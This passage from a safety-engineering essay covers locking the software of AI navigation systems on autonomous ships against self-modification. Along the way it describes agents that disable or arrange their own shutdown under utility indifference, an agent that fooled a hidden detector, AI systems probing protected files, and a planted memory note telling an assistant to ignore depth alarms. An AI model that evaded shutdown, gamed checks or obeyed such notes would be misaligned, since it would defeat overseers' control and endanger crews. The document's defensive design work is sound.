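Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method called utility indifference. It adjusts the shutdown score, which applies once the button is pressed, so that the agent expects the same total whether or not someone presses it. The agent then stops when told to and has no incentive to make a press more or less likely, but it also has no incentive to keep the button working. Suppose the agent could install a faster version of itself that raises its normal score from 10 to 10.1 but ignores the button. The shutdown score is 10 for stopping and −1,000 for carrying on. To equalise the totals, the method adds nothing to the shutdown score for the present version and 1,010.1 for the faster one. The agent therefore expects 10 from the present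 version and 10.1 from the faster one, so it installs the faster one and loses the stop function.

They prove this in general: such an agent would not give up any of its expected score, however little, to preserve its shutdown behaviour while rewriting its code. It also has an incentive to arrange to be stopped if things go badly. In their example, an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It expects to score 5 if it only watches the toss, but 10 if it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. This is because it plans as though only voyages in which the button is not pressed count, and with the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of those.

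They offered the button as a toy model and reported no solution that met all their conditions. Research has continued since 2015, but the result is still a warning against leaving a stop function or a safety limit in files that the agent can edit. The agent needs a reason to preserve those files, and a sensible-looking scoring rule may not give it one. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by two of the researchers, describes the aim as an AI that would preserve the code for switching its goals even if it could access that code. A hard block removes the access, so the code's safety no longer depends on solving this problem.

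Soares and colleagues would not consider a block enough on its own. They thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a smarter-than-human agent might get around limits that its makers thought were solid. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

This is a good argument against relying on a block to contain a system known to have bad incentives, but not against adding one to a system that appears to have none. It also suggests that if the records of refused writes show a system repeatedly trying different routes to a protected file, the owner should take it out of service rather than just strengthen the block. A block also doesn't prevent manipulation, because an agent that cannot edit its own limits may still describe a change misleadingly to the person who can.

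These concerns are distant for most present navigation products. As the 2015 paper points out, it is easy to make a simple agent stop at the press of a button. It becomes difficult with agents that can consider disabling the button or persuading people not to press it.

### Fixed rules for a system trained to use judgement

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company intends its language model Claude to behave, generally favours judgement over fixed rules. It compares Claude to an experienced professional who doesn't need a rigid checklist. But it also gives three circumstances in which clear rules make the most sense, and all three apply to self-modification on a ship.

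- Errors are so costly that people need to be able to predict and evaluate behaviour. A bad change to avoidance software could sink a fishing boat.
- Individual judgement may not be robust enough. A system that assesses its own change may share the change's fault.
- A lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the system. If a voyage-planning assistant may edit its limits for a good enough reason, an intruder only has to send it a convincing reason.

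Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning", because training is imperfect and any version of the model could have harmful values or mistaken views that people need to find and correct. This is similar to the argument about self-checks, though it is a developer's reasoning about a general-purpose language model and not a measurement.

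The constitution has a short list of things that Claude should never do. Anthropic calls these "hard constraints" and reserves them for some especially high-stakes behaviours. Despite the name, they are soft restrictions in the sense used here because they work through training, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. A shipowner can use the same reasons for fixing a rule, but needs something outside the model to enforce it.

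The constitution also makes a case against rules. Training a model to follow a narrow rule can affect its behaviour elsewhere. For example, a model taught always to recommend professional help on emotional topics might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A read-only file should avoid this problem because it restricts the system without retraining it. But rules also fit some unforeseen situations badly, and a read-only file does nothing to fix that.

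### A damaged ship with no connection

Imagine a collision in heavy weather bends a cargo ship's rudder and destroys its satellite antennas. The ship now turns much more slowly to port, so its steering program no longer suits it. The navigation system calculates that a rewritten program would keep the bow into the waves. Nobody ashore can approve the rewrite, and the block prevents the system from making it.

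If a crew is on board, the block does little harm, because they can steer by hand however badly the program fits the damaged rudder. The master should also be on board, with an override that works independently of the navigation system. IMO adds that people should be able to take control after an emergency alarm until the emergency is over, and that the ship should have another safe means of operation if autonomous navigation fails.

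A ship with nobody on board has to rely on what its designers prepared. Under the MASS Code, fallback states should cover the failures the designers identified, and more than one independent state may need to be available at any time, depending on the risk assessment. Machinery should be able to support these states when the connection fails, and the ship should be able to anchor automatically. Anchoring may be enough in shallow water, but in deep water a ship that cannot hold its heading needs a way to steer.

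Designers can therefore add steering programs for damaged conditions, test them ashore and let the system select one. Selecting a tested program is not self-modification, and neither is bounded adaptation, which might increase the rudder command within preset limits. But designers cannot prepare a program for every kind of damage. If steering and sensing depend on ten components, 55 programs would cover the loss of any one (10 cases) or any two (45 cases). If each component independently had a 1% chance of failing on a voyage, the ship would lose three or more on only about one voyage in 9,000. A collision or fire, however, can destroy several neighbouring components at once. IMO recommends considering foreseeable events that affect more than one system, but there are 120 ways to lose exactly three components, and damage is often partial, which adds more cases.

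So some cases will fit no prepared mode. Contingency plans should take over when a fallback state is not enough, but the Code's model form for recording them has a column for "predefined actions", which also have to anticipate the damage. The ship should also raise an alert if it cannot enter a fallback state, but without a connection the alert may reach nobody. A ship outside both its Operational Envelope and any fallback state is in what the Code calls an unsafe state. In that state, the AI might be able to save the ship by rewriting itself, but the block would prevent the rewrite.

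A crewless ship may still have people on board. The IMO expects such ships to be able to accommodate people rescued from the sea and put them in touch with a remote operations centre. If the link is down, those people might not know how to steer the ship.

The earlier calculation even favours the rewrite here. If the ship will almost certainly sink anyway, a dangerous change adds little to the loss and a good one could save everything, so even a poor check would be good enough to act on. This seems to justify an emergency exception to the block.

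With an emergency exception, something has to decide when an emergency is real. If the navigation system decides, it can unlock its own files on any voyage by concluding that the ship is about to be lost, and it would have to reach that conclusion with damaged sensors. An intruder could also lift the block by cutting the link and feeding in false flooding alarms. If communication is lost after a security incident, the Code recommends that the ship stay in a fallback state until secure communication returns, which is almost the opposite of an exception.

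Suppose a real emergency of this kind occurs once in 10,000 voyages, and the system wrongly diagnoses one once in 1,000. Over 10,000 voyages, the exception would lift the block about 11 times, ten of them by mistake. If a rewrite saved the ship in half of the real emergencies, the exception would save half a ship on average. It would lose more ships than it saved if more than one in 20 of the mistaken rewrites led to the loss of a ship.

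If a far more reliable trigger opened the block by mistake only once in 100,000 voyages, the exception would be worth having even if every mistake sank the ship. But by the rule of three, a supplier would need about 300,000 voyages without a mistaken opening to show that rate from experience, and few autonomous ships are in service. Until such evidence exists, the owner should list this case in the risk assessment as a risk that the block leaves in place. An owner who finds the risk unacceptable can keep a crew on board or restrict the ship to waters where a tug could reach it in time.

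## Deciding which parts to lock and which may adapt

A block that covered every file on board would stop a navigation system from tracking a passing ship or loading a new chart, so the designer has to decide what the block should cover. The designer can list every part that can change, ask what hazard a wrong change to each would cause, who could notice it and how soon, and then assign the part to a group. No maritime rule prescribes these steps, but they fit easily into the risk assessment that the owner needs anyway.

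### Listing every part that can change

The supplier's documents are a good place to start. Bureau Veritas recommends a functional analysis that divides a system into functions and states whether each one relies on machine learning and which hardware performs it. The deployer should also list the software and libraries, with versions, and the data that components exchange.

Such documents can easily leave out calibration tables, saved notes, scheduled tasks and hyperparameters (the settings that control how a model learns). Engineers can look for these by running a simulated voyage and comparing everything in storage before and after. Anything that changed but isn't on the list needs an entry. The comparison misses files that could have changed but didn't on that voyage, so engineers also have to check which files each program has permission to write.

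The software that cleans up camera images should have its own entry. Bureau Veritas recommends preparing live data the same way as the training data, as far as practicable. If a noise filter slowly became stronger at sea, the detector would receive images unlike those it was trained on and might miss small boats, even though its learned parameters had not changed.

### What could go wrong, and who would notice

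"The ship does not turn for a fishing boat" is a much easier hazard to assess than "the parameter file changes," because people can work out how a failure to turn might end and what could prevent it.

They also need to know how much time there would be to notice and correct a bad change. Suppose a ship and a fishing boat are closing at a combined 25 knots. If the detector picks up the boat at 5 nautical miles, they will meet in 12 minutes. If a bad change cuts that range to 1 mile, only 2.4 minutes remain, and an officer who relies on the system might first learn of the change during those minutes. A wrong estimate of the ship's speed at a given engine power would show up in the engine records over several weeks, and an engineer could correct it before it mattered.

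Which parts to lock also depends on whether anyone is on the bridge. On the ore carrier that Polaris Shipping is studying, nobody would be looking out of the window during the unmanned periods. A choice of locked and adaptive parts that is sound for a crewed bridge therefore needs another review before the owner leaves the bridge empty.

### Three groups

- Locked in service: the system cannot change the part while the ship relies on it. People can still change it through an authorised change.
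- Bounded adaptation: the system may adjust a named value within its tested limits.
- Freely changeable data: the information can change without a new approval of the software. The positions of nearby ships are an example.

"Freely" means that the software doesn't need to be approved again after the change, but it doesn't specify who may make the change. For example, a new chart doesn't require anyone to reapprove the navigation program, but the program should not write the chart itself.

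The safest approach is to start with every part locked and require a reason before letting any part adapt. A value may adapt within set bounds if engineers can test the whole permitted range, the worst value in that range would not cause a hazard before someone noticed, and the system or the crew can restore a safe default immediately.

Testing every combination of settings is practical only when few values can change. One value with 11 settings needs 11 tests. Six such values have 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, combinations, and a simulator that takes one minute per test would need more than three years to run them all. Engineers can reduce the number of tests by showing that some values do not affect each other, but they can do little of this with a neural network because its parameters act together.

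Limiting how far each parameter may move is also not enough, because many small changes may add up to a large change in what the ship does. For example, suppose one unit of a network multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by its own parameter and adds the results. If every input is 1 and every parameter increases by 0.01, the sum increases by 10.

Some products conflict with this assignment from the start. According to Bureau Veritas, decision-making models, such as those that use Q-learning, are designed to keep updating their internal parameters from new data and feedback. An owner buying one should ask whether the supplier can deliver it with learning switched off.

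### How STPA and RBAT help

IMO refers designers to several risk assessment methods, including STPA and RBAT. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers unsafe commands as well as broken components. This suits self-modification because a program that has rewritten itself may run without any fault and still steer the ship badly.

An STPA team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For collision avoidance, the loss is a collision and the hazard is passing too close to another vessel. The team then draws the control structure. The master instructs the navigation system, the system sends a heading to the autopilot, and the autopilot moves the rudder, while radar and cameras send back data.

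For each command, the team asks what would happen if the system:

- failed to give it;
- gave it when it should not;
- gave it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stopped it too soon or continued it too long.

Finally, the team looks for what could cause each unsafe command. For example, the AI might fail to order a turn for a crossing vessel because of a changed detector, a smaller passing distance, a heavier weight on fuel or a wrong speed prediction. The designer lists the part responsible for each cause and checks whether anything between that part and the rudder would still prevent an accident. If nothing would, the part should be locked.

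The diagram also shows whether the navigation system can modify itself. The supplier's updates go through testing and approval before they reach the ship's software. If the system can write to its own files, the team has to draw a second path that skips both steps.

The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), is specific to automated ships. Analysts describe which functions the ship automates and who supervises them, identify the hazards, and assess how severe the worst outcome would be and how well the safeguards would prevent it. The method is useful for new software, which lacks the long record needed to estimate a failure rate.

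Under the MASS Code, safeguards should consist mainly of independent layers, and the IMO wants their number to be proportional to the risk. A designer can apply this by assuming one part has changed wrongly and counting the layers that remain. If the navigation system mispredicts the ship's speed, an independent monitor and an alert officer may still catch the error. But if the monitor uses the same prediction, it will miss the error too, leaving only the officer to catch it. A wrong change to the monitor removes a layer of protection against every hazard it covers, which is a strong reason to lock the monitor.

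Both methods still require judgment in making the assignment. One team may count the officer as an independent layer, while another may argue that an officer who has watched the system work for months no longer checks it closely. The designer should record which view the assignment depends on.

### A collision-avoidance system on a cargo ship

On a hypothetical cargo ship with an officer on the bridge, the collision-avoidance system changes course and speed without needing the officer's approval, and plans to pass other vessels at a distance of at least 1 nautical mile. The figures here are illustrative, and an actual ship would need limits based on its own tests.

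| Part | Hazard if it changes wrongly | Who could notice, and when | Assignment and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned parameters | The ship overlooks some small craft | Perhaps nobody before a near miss | Locked, because nobody can test every combination of values |
| Code | Any function may fail | The crew would see a crash at once but might never see a subtle fault | Locked, because new code could ignore the limits on other parts |
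| Objective | The ship gives up passing room to save fuel | The officer, after several close passes | Locked, because tests of the detector would still succeed |
| Minimum passing distance | The ship accepts closer encounters | The officer, during an encounter | Locked at 1 mile; the master may increase it within a tested range |
| ODD limits | The system keeps steering in fog it cannot handle | The officer, by comparing conditions with the approved document | Locked, because these limits determine when people take over |
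| Independent monitor | A dangerous command reaches the rudder | Nobody, until the main system makes a mistake | Locked, because it protects against errors in the other parts |
| Update checker | The ship accepts unapproved software | Probably nobody on board | Locked, because a faulty checker could admit changes to every other part |
| Logs | Investigators cannot reconstruct an accident | Investigators, when it is too late | Old entries locked; the system may add new ones because it has to record events |
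| Electronic charts | The ship relies on a wrong depth | The officer, by checking another source | Freely changeable data, because charts need frequent corrections; only the official publisher supplies them |
| Hull-fouling correction | The system mispredicts the ship's speed | An engineer, at a monthly review | Bounded between 0.90 and 1.00, moving at most 0.005 a week, because engineers can test this range |
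| Voyage plan | The route leads into danger | The master, before approving it | Freely changeable data, because every voyage differs; the system needs the master's approval for each change |

The row for the voyage plan follows paragraph 16.4.1.1 of the MASS Code. IMO recommends that the master's approval include checking that the plan is correct, so a button that accepts every proposal without showing the route would be a poor way to meet that recommendation.

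Turning to avoid another ship does not normally change the voyage plan. Under a separate provision of the Code, a navigation system should follow the route within predefined limits of deviation and alert the master if conditions require departing from the plan. Those limits belong in the locked group. Otherwise, the system could widen them from 1 mile to 20 and leave the planned route without editing the plan.

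Charts pose a different problem because the ship may find errors in them. If the echo sounder measures 9 metres where the chart shows 15, the system should use the shallower figure, warn the officer and save the measurement separately from the chart. This keeps the official chart available for comparison and prevents readings from a faulty echo sounder from gradually altering it.

### Setting a limit for hull fouling

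Weed and barnacles roughen a hull, so the ship goes more slowly at the same engine power. To account for this, the system multiplies the speed it expects from a clean hull by a hull-fouling correction. Required power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so a ship with a correction of 0.90 needs 1/0.90³, or about 1.37, times the power it would need with a clean hull to keep the same speed.

The designer needs to know how much harm a wrong value could do. At 15 knots the ship covers 3 miles in 12 minutes. A 10% error would throw off its predicted position by up to 0.3 miles, so in the worst case a pass planned at 1 mile would happen at 0.7 miles. If simulator trials show that 0.7 miles is safe for this ship, the range allowed for the value is acceptable. If they don't, the designer can narrow that range or make the system plan for 1.3 miles.

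The weekly limit of 0.005 means the correction needs 20 weeks to cross its whole range, so even an engineer who checks it only once a month would have several chances to find an error. Each weekly change moves the 12-minute prediction by at most 0.015 miles, or about 28 metres.

The same limit also slows recovery after divers clean the hull. A correction of 0.93 would take 14 weeks to return to 1.00 by itself, so an engineer should reset it. If the correction reaches 0.90, the system should hold it there and raise an alert, since the real cause could be a damaged propeller or a rope around the shaft.

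### Stored notes and instructions

A voyage-planning assistant based on a language model may keep many more lasting notes than a conventional collision-avoidance system, which keeps few. Shao and colleagues showed in experiments that saved notes can make an agent less safe even when its parameters are frozen.

Standing instructions are therefore best treated as code and locked. It is harder to decide whether to lock the notes that the assistant makes as it works, because a note worded as a record can have the same effect as an instruction. A rule that permits records and forbids instructions would allow "The pilot boarded at 06:10" and block "Ignore depth alarms off Kobe". But it would also allow "Depth alarms off Kobe have always been false", which could equally lead the assistant to ignore those alarms.

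Deleting all notes at the end of each voyage keeps bad advice from carrying over to the next, but it also discards useful experience, and the assistant's own notes can still mislead it during a month-long passage. Alternatively, a person could approve notes before the assistant can reuse them. If the assistant writes 20 notes a day for 30 days, the reviewer has 600 to read, which takes ten hours at a minute each. Few owners would pay for careful review on that scale.

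A more practical compromise is to replace most free text with fixed fields, such as the port, the date and the delay in hours. The assistant can then learn that a port often causes delays but has nowhere to store advice about alarms. A person can review the few notes that don't fit the fields. This limits what the assistant can remember, which is a loss if the owner bought it to learn from unusual situations.

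### Data that act as a program

Ordinary computers store programs and data in the same kinds of memory, and the two differ in how other software uses them. Suppose a collision-avoidance program reads a table that assigns a risk multiplier to each type of vessel. Changing the multiplier for small craft from 1 to 0 would make the program treat a collision with one as harmless. A check of the program's code would find nothing wrong because the table is data, but the ship would behave as though someone had deleted the avoidance routine for small craft.

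Files in a common format for saving Python objects, which developers also use for trained models, can run commands when a program opens them. If a supplier classified such a file as harmless data, anyone able to write to it would have a way to run new code on the ship.

For each data file, the designer should therefore ask what harm the worst possible contents could do. If a fixed program accepts only a latitude, a longitude and a speed for each waypoint, and rejects values outside set ranges, the worst result is a bad route, which the master can see before approving it. If the route file may also contain a script, that script could do anything that the program running it has permission to do, so it should be locked or, better, removed.

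The IMO recommends that data for a navigation system be in a machine-readable format. Fixed fields make such data easier to check, but a script is also machine-readable, so a machine-readable format alone does not make a file safe.

Even with read-only storage, a capable program could use its working memory to calculate what an altered version of itself would do, then follow the answer without changing any protected file. This resembles the extra layer of instructions that Omohundro thought a self-improving system might build on top of its own code. The monitor and the fixed limits can still prevent the most dangerous commands, because calculating an answer does not give a program the power to act on it, but they would not prevent a poor decision within the limits. Clearing the working memory at each restart at least keeps such a layer from becoming permanent.

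The boundary between data and program is reasonably clear for conventional navigation software, whose designers can specify every kind of input. But any text a language model reads might influence what it does next, and no file format completely removes that possibility. This is a good reason to keep such a model away from steering, or to limit it to proposing changes in fixed fields that another program checks.

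### The price of locking

Locking has safety drawbacks as well as commercial ones. In its sample risk assessment, Bureau Veritas lists "lack of update" as a cause of hazards, with consequences that include data drift (a change in the input data over time) and a shorter system lifetime. The choice of which parts to lock should keep these drawbacks as small as possible.

Hull fouling is the easiest change to adapt to, because one bounded number captures most of the effect. The same approach only partly works for ageing sensors. A bounded brightness correction can compensate for a camera that has become less sensitive, but it cannot restore detail lost to a scratched lens, and it amplifies noise if it is too strong. Eventually, a technician has to replace the camera.

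New traffic patterns are a more serious problem. A frozen detector may not have been trained on the craft that service a new wind farm, and changing a single setting won't enable it to recognise them. It may also have had gaps from the start. In Bureau Veritas's sample documentation, one training dataset consists mostly of daylight pictures and another contains few small vessels. Locking the model preserves those weaknesses until the next update.

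The time between updates makes a large difference. Suppose a detector misses 2% of small craft when it is new, and changing traffic raises this by 0.1 percentage points a month. If an annual update restores the original performance, the miss rate averages 0.6 points above the original 2%. With an update every three months, the average increase is only 0.15 points. The more frequent updates would remove three-quarters of the loss without letting the model learn at sea, but the owner would have to pay for four rounds of testing a year.

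Unforeseen damage remains the best argument for more adaptation on board. A bent rudder can change a ship's steering in seconds, too quickly for a quarterly update to help. Control engineers have worked on this problem for decades, and their experience gives some idea of what bounded adaptation can achieve.

### Adaptive ship autopilots

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings as the machine or its surroundings change. Adaptive autopilots have been common on merchant ships for decades, because the same rudder angle has different effects at different speeds and loads.

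A simple model of steering shows what an adaptive autopilot adjusts. If *r* is the rate of turn and δ the rudder angle, then *T* d*r*/d*t* + *r* = *K*δ. *K* describes how strongly the ship responds to its rudder, and *T* how slowly the turn builds up. In a steady turn, *r* = *K*δ, so with *K* at 0.05 per second, 10 degrees of rudder turn the ship by 30 degrees a minute. At half the speed, *K* falls by roughly half, and the autopilot needs about twice as much rudder for the same turn. An adaptive autopilot can estimate *K* from recent rudder movements and scale its commands to match.

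The estimate is least reliable after the ship has gone straight for several days, because the autopilot has little information about how the ship turns and waves can slowly pull *K* away from its true value. If *K* has fallen to half the correct figure when the ship reaches port, the autopilot will order twice the necessary rudder and the ship may swing past the intended heading. Designers can reduce this risk by pausing the estimate while the rudder is nearly still and by limiting the range of *K*.

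The long use of these autopilots is good evidence that a shipboard system can safely adjust a few well-understood numbers. It does not support anything broader, because these autopilots do not decide which vessels to avoid and cannot change the rule by which they adapt. Long use also does not establish how often they fail.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15, an American rocket plane, provides a more serious warning. Only the third aircraft in the programme had an adaptive flight control system. On 15 November 1967, that aircraft entered uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet (about 70 kilometres) and close to Mach 5, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. The pilot, Michael Adams, was killed.

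The adaptive system was Honeywell's MH-96. It adjusted its gain, meaning how strongly it moved the controls in response to an error. The controls have little effect in very thin air, so the gain has to be high there, but the same gain is excessive in thicker air. The system raised the gain until it detected small oscillations, then lowered it. The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017) describes how the system set the aircraft oscillating in pitch as the aircraft fell into thicker air, until aerodynamic forces broke the aircraft apart.

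NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the start of the accident to an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment, which spread into the guidance and control equipment. The adaptive system also contributed, even though it had worked on earlier flights. The accident happened on this aircraft's 65th flight. By the rule of three, 64 flights without a loss could show only that the risk of one was below about 1 in 21 per flight, so the earlier successes were never strong evidence of safety.

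Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the failure in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, using a detailed model of the aircraft and the MH-96. They then designed a new adaptive controller with a mathematical proof of stability and tested it in simulation under the conditions in which the original had failed. Their work suggests that the fault lay in an early design and that adaptive control need not be unsafe. NASA has borrowed concepts from the X-15 for the adaptive control of its Space Launch System rocket.

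A proof of this kind depends on assumptions about how the aircraft behaves and how the controller adapts, so it would not cover a system that could rewrite its own adaptation rule. A ship's designer could use the approach for steering, where the equations are well known, but nobody has a comparable equation for how a detector should respond to a wooden boat in rain.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, which reports a NASA Engineering and Safety Center review, calls the accident the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. This is encouraging, but we can't calculate an accident rate without knowing how many flights such vehicles have made. Ships also move far more slowly than rocket planes, so people have more time to intervene. The most relevant lesson for ships is that a fault outside the adaptive control system took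 the aircraft into conditions where adaptation made matters worse. A ship's system should therefore return an adaptive value to a tested default when its sensors disagree or it leaves its ODD, unless engineers have tested the adaptation for that situation.

### NASA's F-15 flight tests

NASA later tested adaptation to damage on a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that learned in flight. The network compared the aircraft's motion with a reference model's prediction and adjusted the controls to reduce the difference. NASA planned the tests for a limited flight envelope, with failures simulated through the control system.

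*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a test in which researchers froze one of the aircraft's two stabilators, the moving tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. A command to raise the nose then had only about half its usual effect and also made the aircraft roll. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft to compare handling with and without the network's help. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but a new problem appeared in roll.

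The other test made the aircraft less stable by altering the signals to its canards, the small wings near the nose. Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that the network improved the aircraft's stability margins in this test. The simulated failure was milder than the researchers had intended, because the real aircraft was more stable than their model predicted. The result is therefore weaker evidence about severe damage than the test plan would suggest.

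In a summary of the programme, Bosworth reported that the network generally behaved as predicted. Its parameters moved in the correct direction, and turbulence and sensor noise did not harm its learning. The only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. With the frozen stabilator, however, the pilot and the network were both adapting to the same damage, and the network's adaptation introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other.

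These tests are the best evidence here for letting a damaged ship adjust its own steering. They show that a learning controller can help after a failure it had not been told about. But the tests were closely supervised and limited to a restricted range of operating conditions, with a mechanism that could disengage the network. So they support a tested emergency steering mode with firm limits much more strongly than they support a navigation system that rewrites itself.

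An officer or remote operator could have the same problem as the F-15's pilot. Suppose a damaged rudder has half its usual effect. The officer doubles the rudder order to compensate, and the autopilot, having also adapted to the damage, doubles it again. The rudder then moves four times as far as it would have before the damage, and the ship turns twice as fast as the officer intended. Trials of an adaptive steering mode should therefore include people at the controls, and the mode should stop adjusting its settings as soon as someone takes over.

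## Building the block

After choosing which parts to lock, the designer must put whatever enforces the restriction outside everything the AI can write to. For example, if a collision-avoidance system may not raise its own detection threshold, it must have no write access to the threshold, to the program that blocks the change, or to the settings that give that program its authority. If it can write to any one of these, the restriction is no longer a hard block.

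NASA's design principles for spacecraft software apply much the same rule. Engineers on the ground should be able to send up new code, but writing to program memory should stay disabled until they enable it for an update. The principles also advise against self-modifying code because it is error-prone and hard to read, test and maintain. That advice concerns conventional programs that overwrite their own instructions, so it is not evidence about learning agents. But disabling writes to program memory works the same way whether the forbidden write comes from a software fault, radiation or an AI pursuing its objective.

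### Six ways to prevent a change

A designer can rank the available means by how far each one lies from the AI's reach.

| Means | How it prevents a change | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Physical write protection | A switch or wire on the storage chip disables writing, whatever any program requests | That the stored version was a good one |
| Separate computer | Another machine holds the protected files and accepts only a few kinds of message from the AI | That the other machine handles every message correctly |
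| Operating-system permissions | The operating system refuses writes from the AI's account | That the operating system has no faults, or that nobody has given the account too much access |
| Checks in the application | Part of the AI's own program tests each proposed change | That a fault elsewhere in the program leaves the check intact |
| Instructions | A text tells the AI what it must not change | That the AI follows the text |
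| Training | Developers reward the model for leaving its files alone | That the model behaves the same way in a new situation |

The first three can be hard blocks, but the last two are always soft restrictions. A check in the application is a hard block only if the AI cannot write to the code that contains it, which is difficult to arrange when the AI and the check share the same memory. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, an agent defeated a hidden detector because the agent's own program wrote the markers the detector relied on.

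The ranking assumes that engineers have set up each method properly. If the AI's account can log in to a separate computer as an administrator, that computer gives little protection, and well-chosen permissions would be a better barrier.

Stronger blocks are also harder to work with. If a technician has to go aboard and move a switch for every update, a fleet of 100 ships, each updated four times a year, needs 400 visits a year. An owner might reasonably let a separate update computer control the write-protect line instead, so that staff ashore can install an approved version by satellite. The AI still can't reach the line, but the block now depends on the update computer's software as well as the wiring.

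### Hashes and signatures

Write protection prevents changes to a file, but a ship also needs to confirm that the file is the approved one. It can do this with a hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents.

In a toy version, the model has four parameters: 12, 7, 30 and 5. The ship multiplies each by its position in the file, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The sum is 12 + 14 + 90 + 20 = 136, which leaves 4. If the second parameter changes from 7 to 8, the sum is 138 and the remainder is 6, so the ship can detect that the file has changed.

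This toy hash has only 33 possible values, so many different files share each one. SHA-256, a standard hash, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values (about 10⁷⁷), and nobody has published a practical way to produce two files with the same value.

A hash doesn't show who made the file, and a program that could replace the model might also replace the stored hash. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The supplier signs the file with a private key kept ashore, and the ship carries a public key that can only check signatures.

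In a toy signature scheme, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both are used with remainders after division by 33. To sign a file whose hash is 4, the supplier calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. This is the signature. The ship calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, and accepts the file because 4 matches its hash. If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 6, the signature still gives 4, so the ship rejects it. The altered file would need the signature 30, which the supplier can calculate with the private key. With numbers this small, anyone could also find 30 by trial and error, but real keys of this type typically have more than 600 digits.

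A model normally consists of several files, such as parameters, settings and calibration data. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a format that lists every file with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list. On a ship, parameters from version 2.1 and settings from version 2.0 might each be genuine but work badly together, and this mixture fails the check against a single signed list.

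The AI chipmaker NVIDIA already uses this format to sign every model in its online catalogue. Maruseac and colleagues also plan to let the signature cover facts about a model, including its version and the sources of its training data. A signed version number would help a surveyor, since the MASS Code's model certificate record has no column for the version. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also aims for tamper-proof records.

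A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. It doesn't show that the model works well, because a supplier can sign a detector that misses wooden boats. It also doesn't show that the file is the latest version, so the ship has to keep a separate record of the version it should be running.

### From power-on to the first command

The checks have to start from something that needs no checking itself. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes the usual arrangement on land, in which a hardware "root of trust" confirms the first program and each program then validates the next. Applied to the collision-avoidance system, the sequence could run as follows:

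1. The processor starts from boot code that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. This code includes the public key, and no program on the ship can change either.
2. The boot code checks the signature on the next program, which loads the operating system. If the check fails, the boot code tries a backup copy.
3. After the same kind of check, the operating system starts. It verifies the signature on the list of model files, calculates the hash of each file and compares it with the list.
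4. The operating system loads the model into working memory from storage that is read-only while the ship is in service. It also displays the software version and checksum (a simple kind of hash), as NASA recommends at power-on, so that an officer can compare them with the approval documents.
5. The AI starts under an account that has no permission to write to the protected storage or to change its own permissions.
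6. The independent monitor starts on its own processor, from its own storage. Only when the monitor reports that it is working does the autopilot accept headings from the AI.

The system still has to save some data. Its log can go to another device that adds new entries but doesn't alter old ones. For bounded adaptation, the AI can send each proposed value to a small separate program that enforces the limits. If the hull-fouling correction is 0.950 and may move by 0.005 a week, this program accepts 0.953 and refuses 0.960. The AI never writes to the stored value directly, so a mistake in its arithmetic cannot move the value outside the tested range.

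If a restart takes 90 seconds, a ship at 15 knots travels nearly 0.4 nautical miles without help from the system, so someone or something else has to steer. The IMO asks that people be able to restart systems safely after maintenance, with time allowed for rebooting.

The sequence also verifies files only as they load. A ship may run for weeks without a restart, and in that time a fault could alter the copy in working memory. The processor can mark this memory as read-only too, and NASA mentions periodic memory checks as a further protection. Neither would stop the AI from behaving differently because of notes or data it is allowed to use.

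### When the AI attempts a forbidden write

The system described earlier raised false warnings in three storms and determined that a higher threshold would prevent them. When it tries to open the threshold file for writing, the operating system returns an error because the AI's account lacks permission. If somebody had set the permission wrongly, the request would reach the storage device, where the write protection would stop it.

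The navigation program must handle the refusal. A badly written program might crash, or repeat the request thousands of times a second until it has no capacity left to track ships. Engineers should therefore trigger refused writes in trials and confirm that the system keeps tracking and steering with the old threshold.

The operating system records each blocked attempt by the AI to modify itself, because the AI could leave an attempt out of a log it wrote itself. A useful entry includes the time, the program, the file, the software version and what the ship was doing. The operating system then raises an alert. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) recommends no more than one alert per situation where practicable, so 500 identical refusals should produce one alert with a count of 500.

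What happens next should follow a plan. NASA recommends that software detect credible faults and react to them in a way that its designers have laid down beforehand. For this system, the plan might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One refused write, with all files and the monitor in order | Record it, alert the officer and carry on |
| Repeated attempts, or attempts on several protected files | Raise an alarm; the officer takes over and leaves the system out of service until the supplier has investigated |
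| A stored file no longer matches its hash | Keep running the copy already in memory, raise an alarm, and do not restart until someone is ready to steer |
| The monitor stops responding | Cut the AI's connection to the autopilot; the officer steers, or a ship without crew enters a fallback state |

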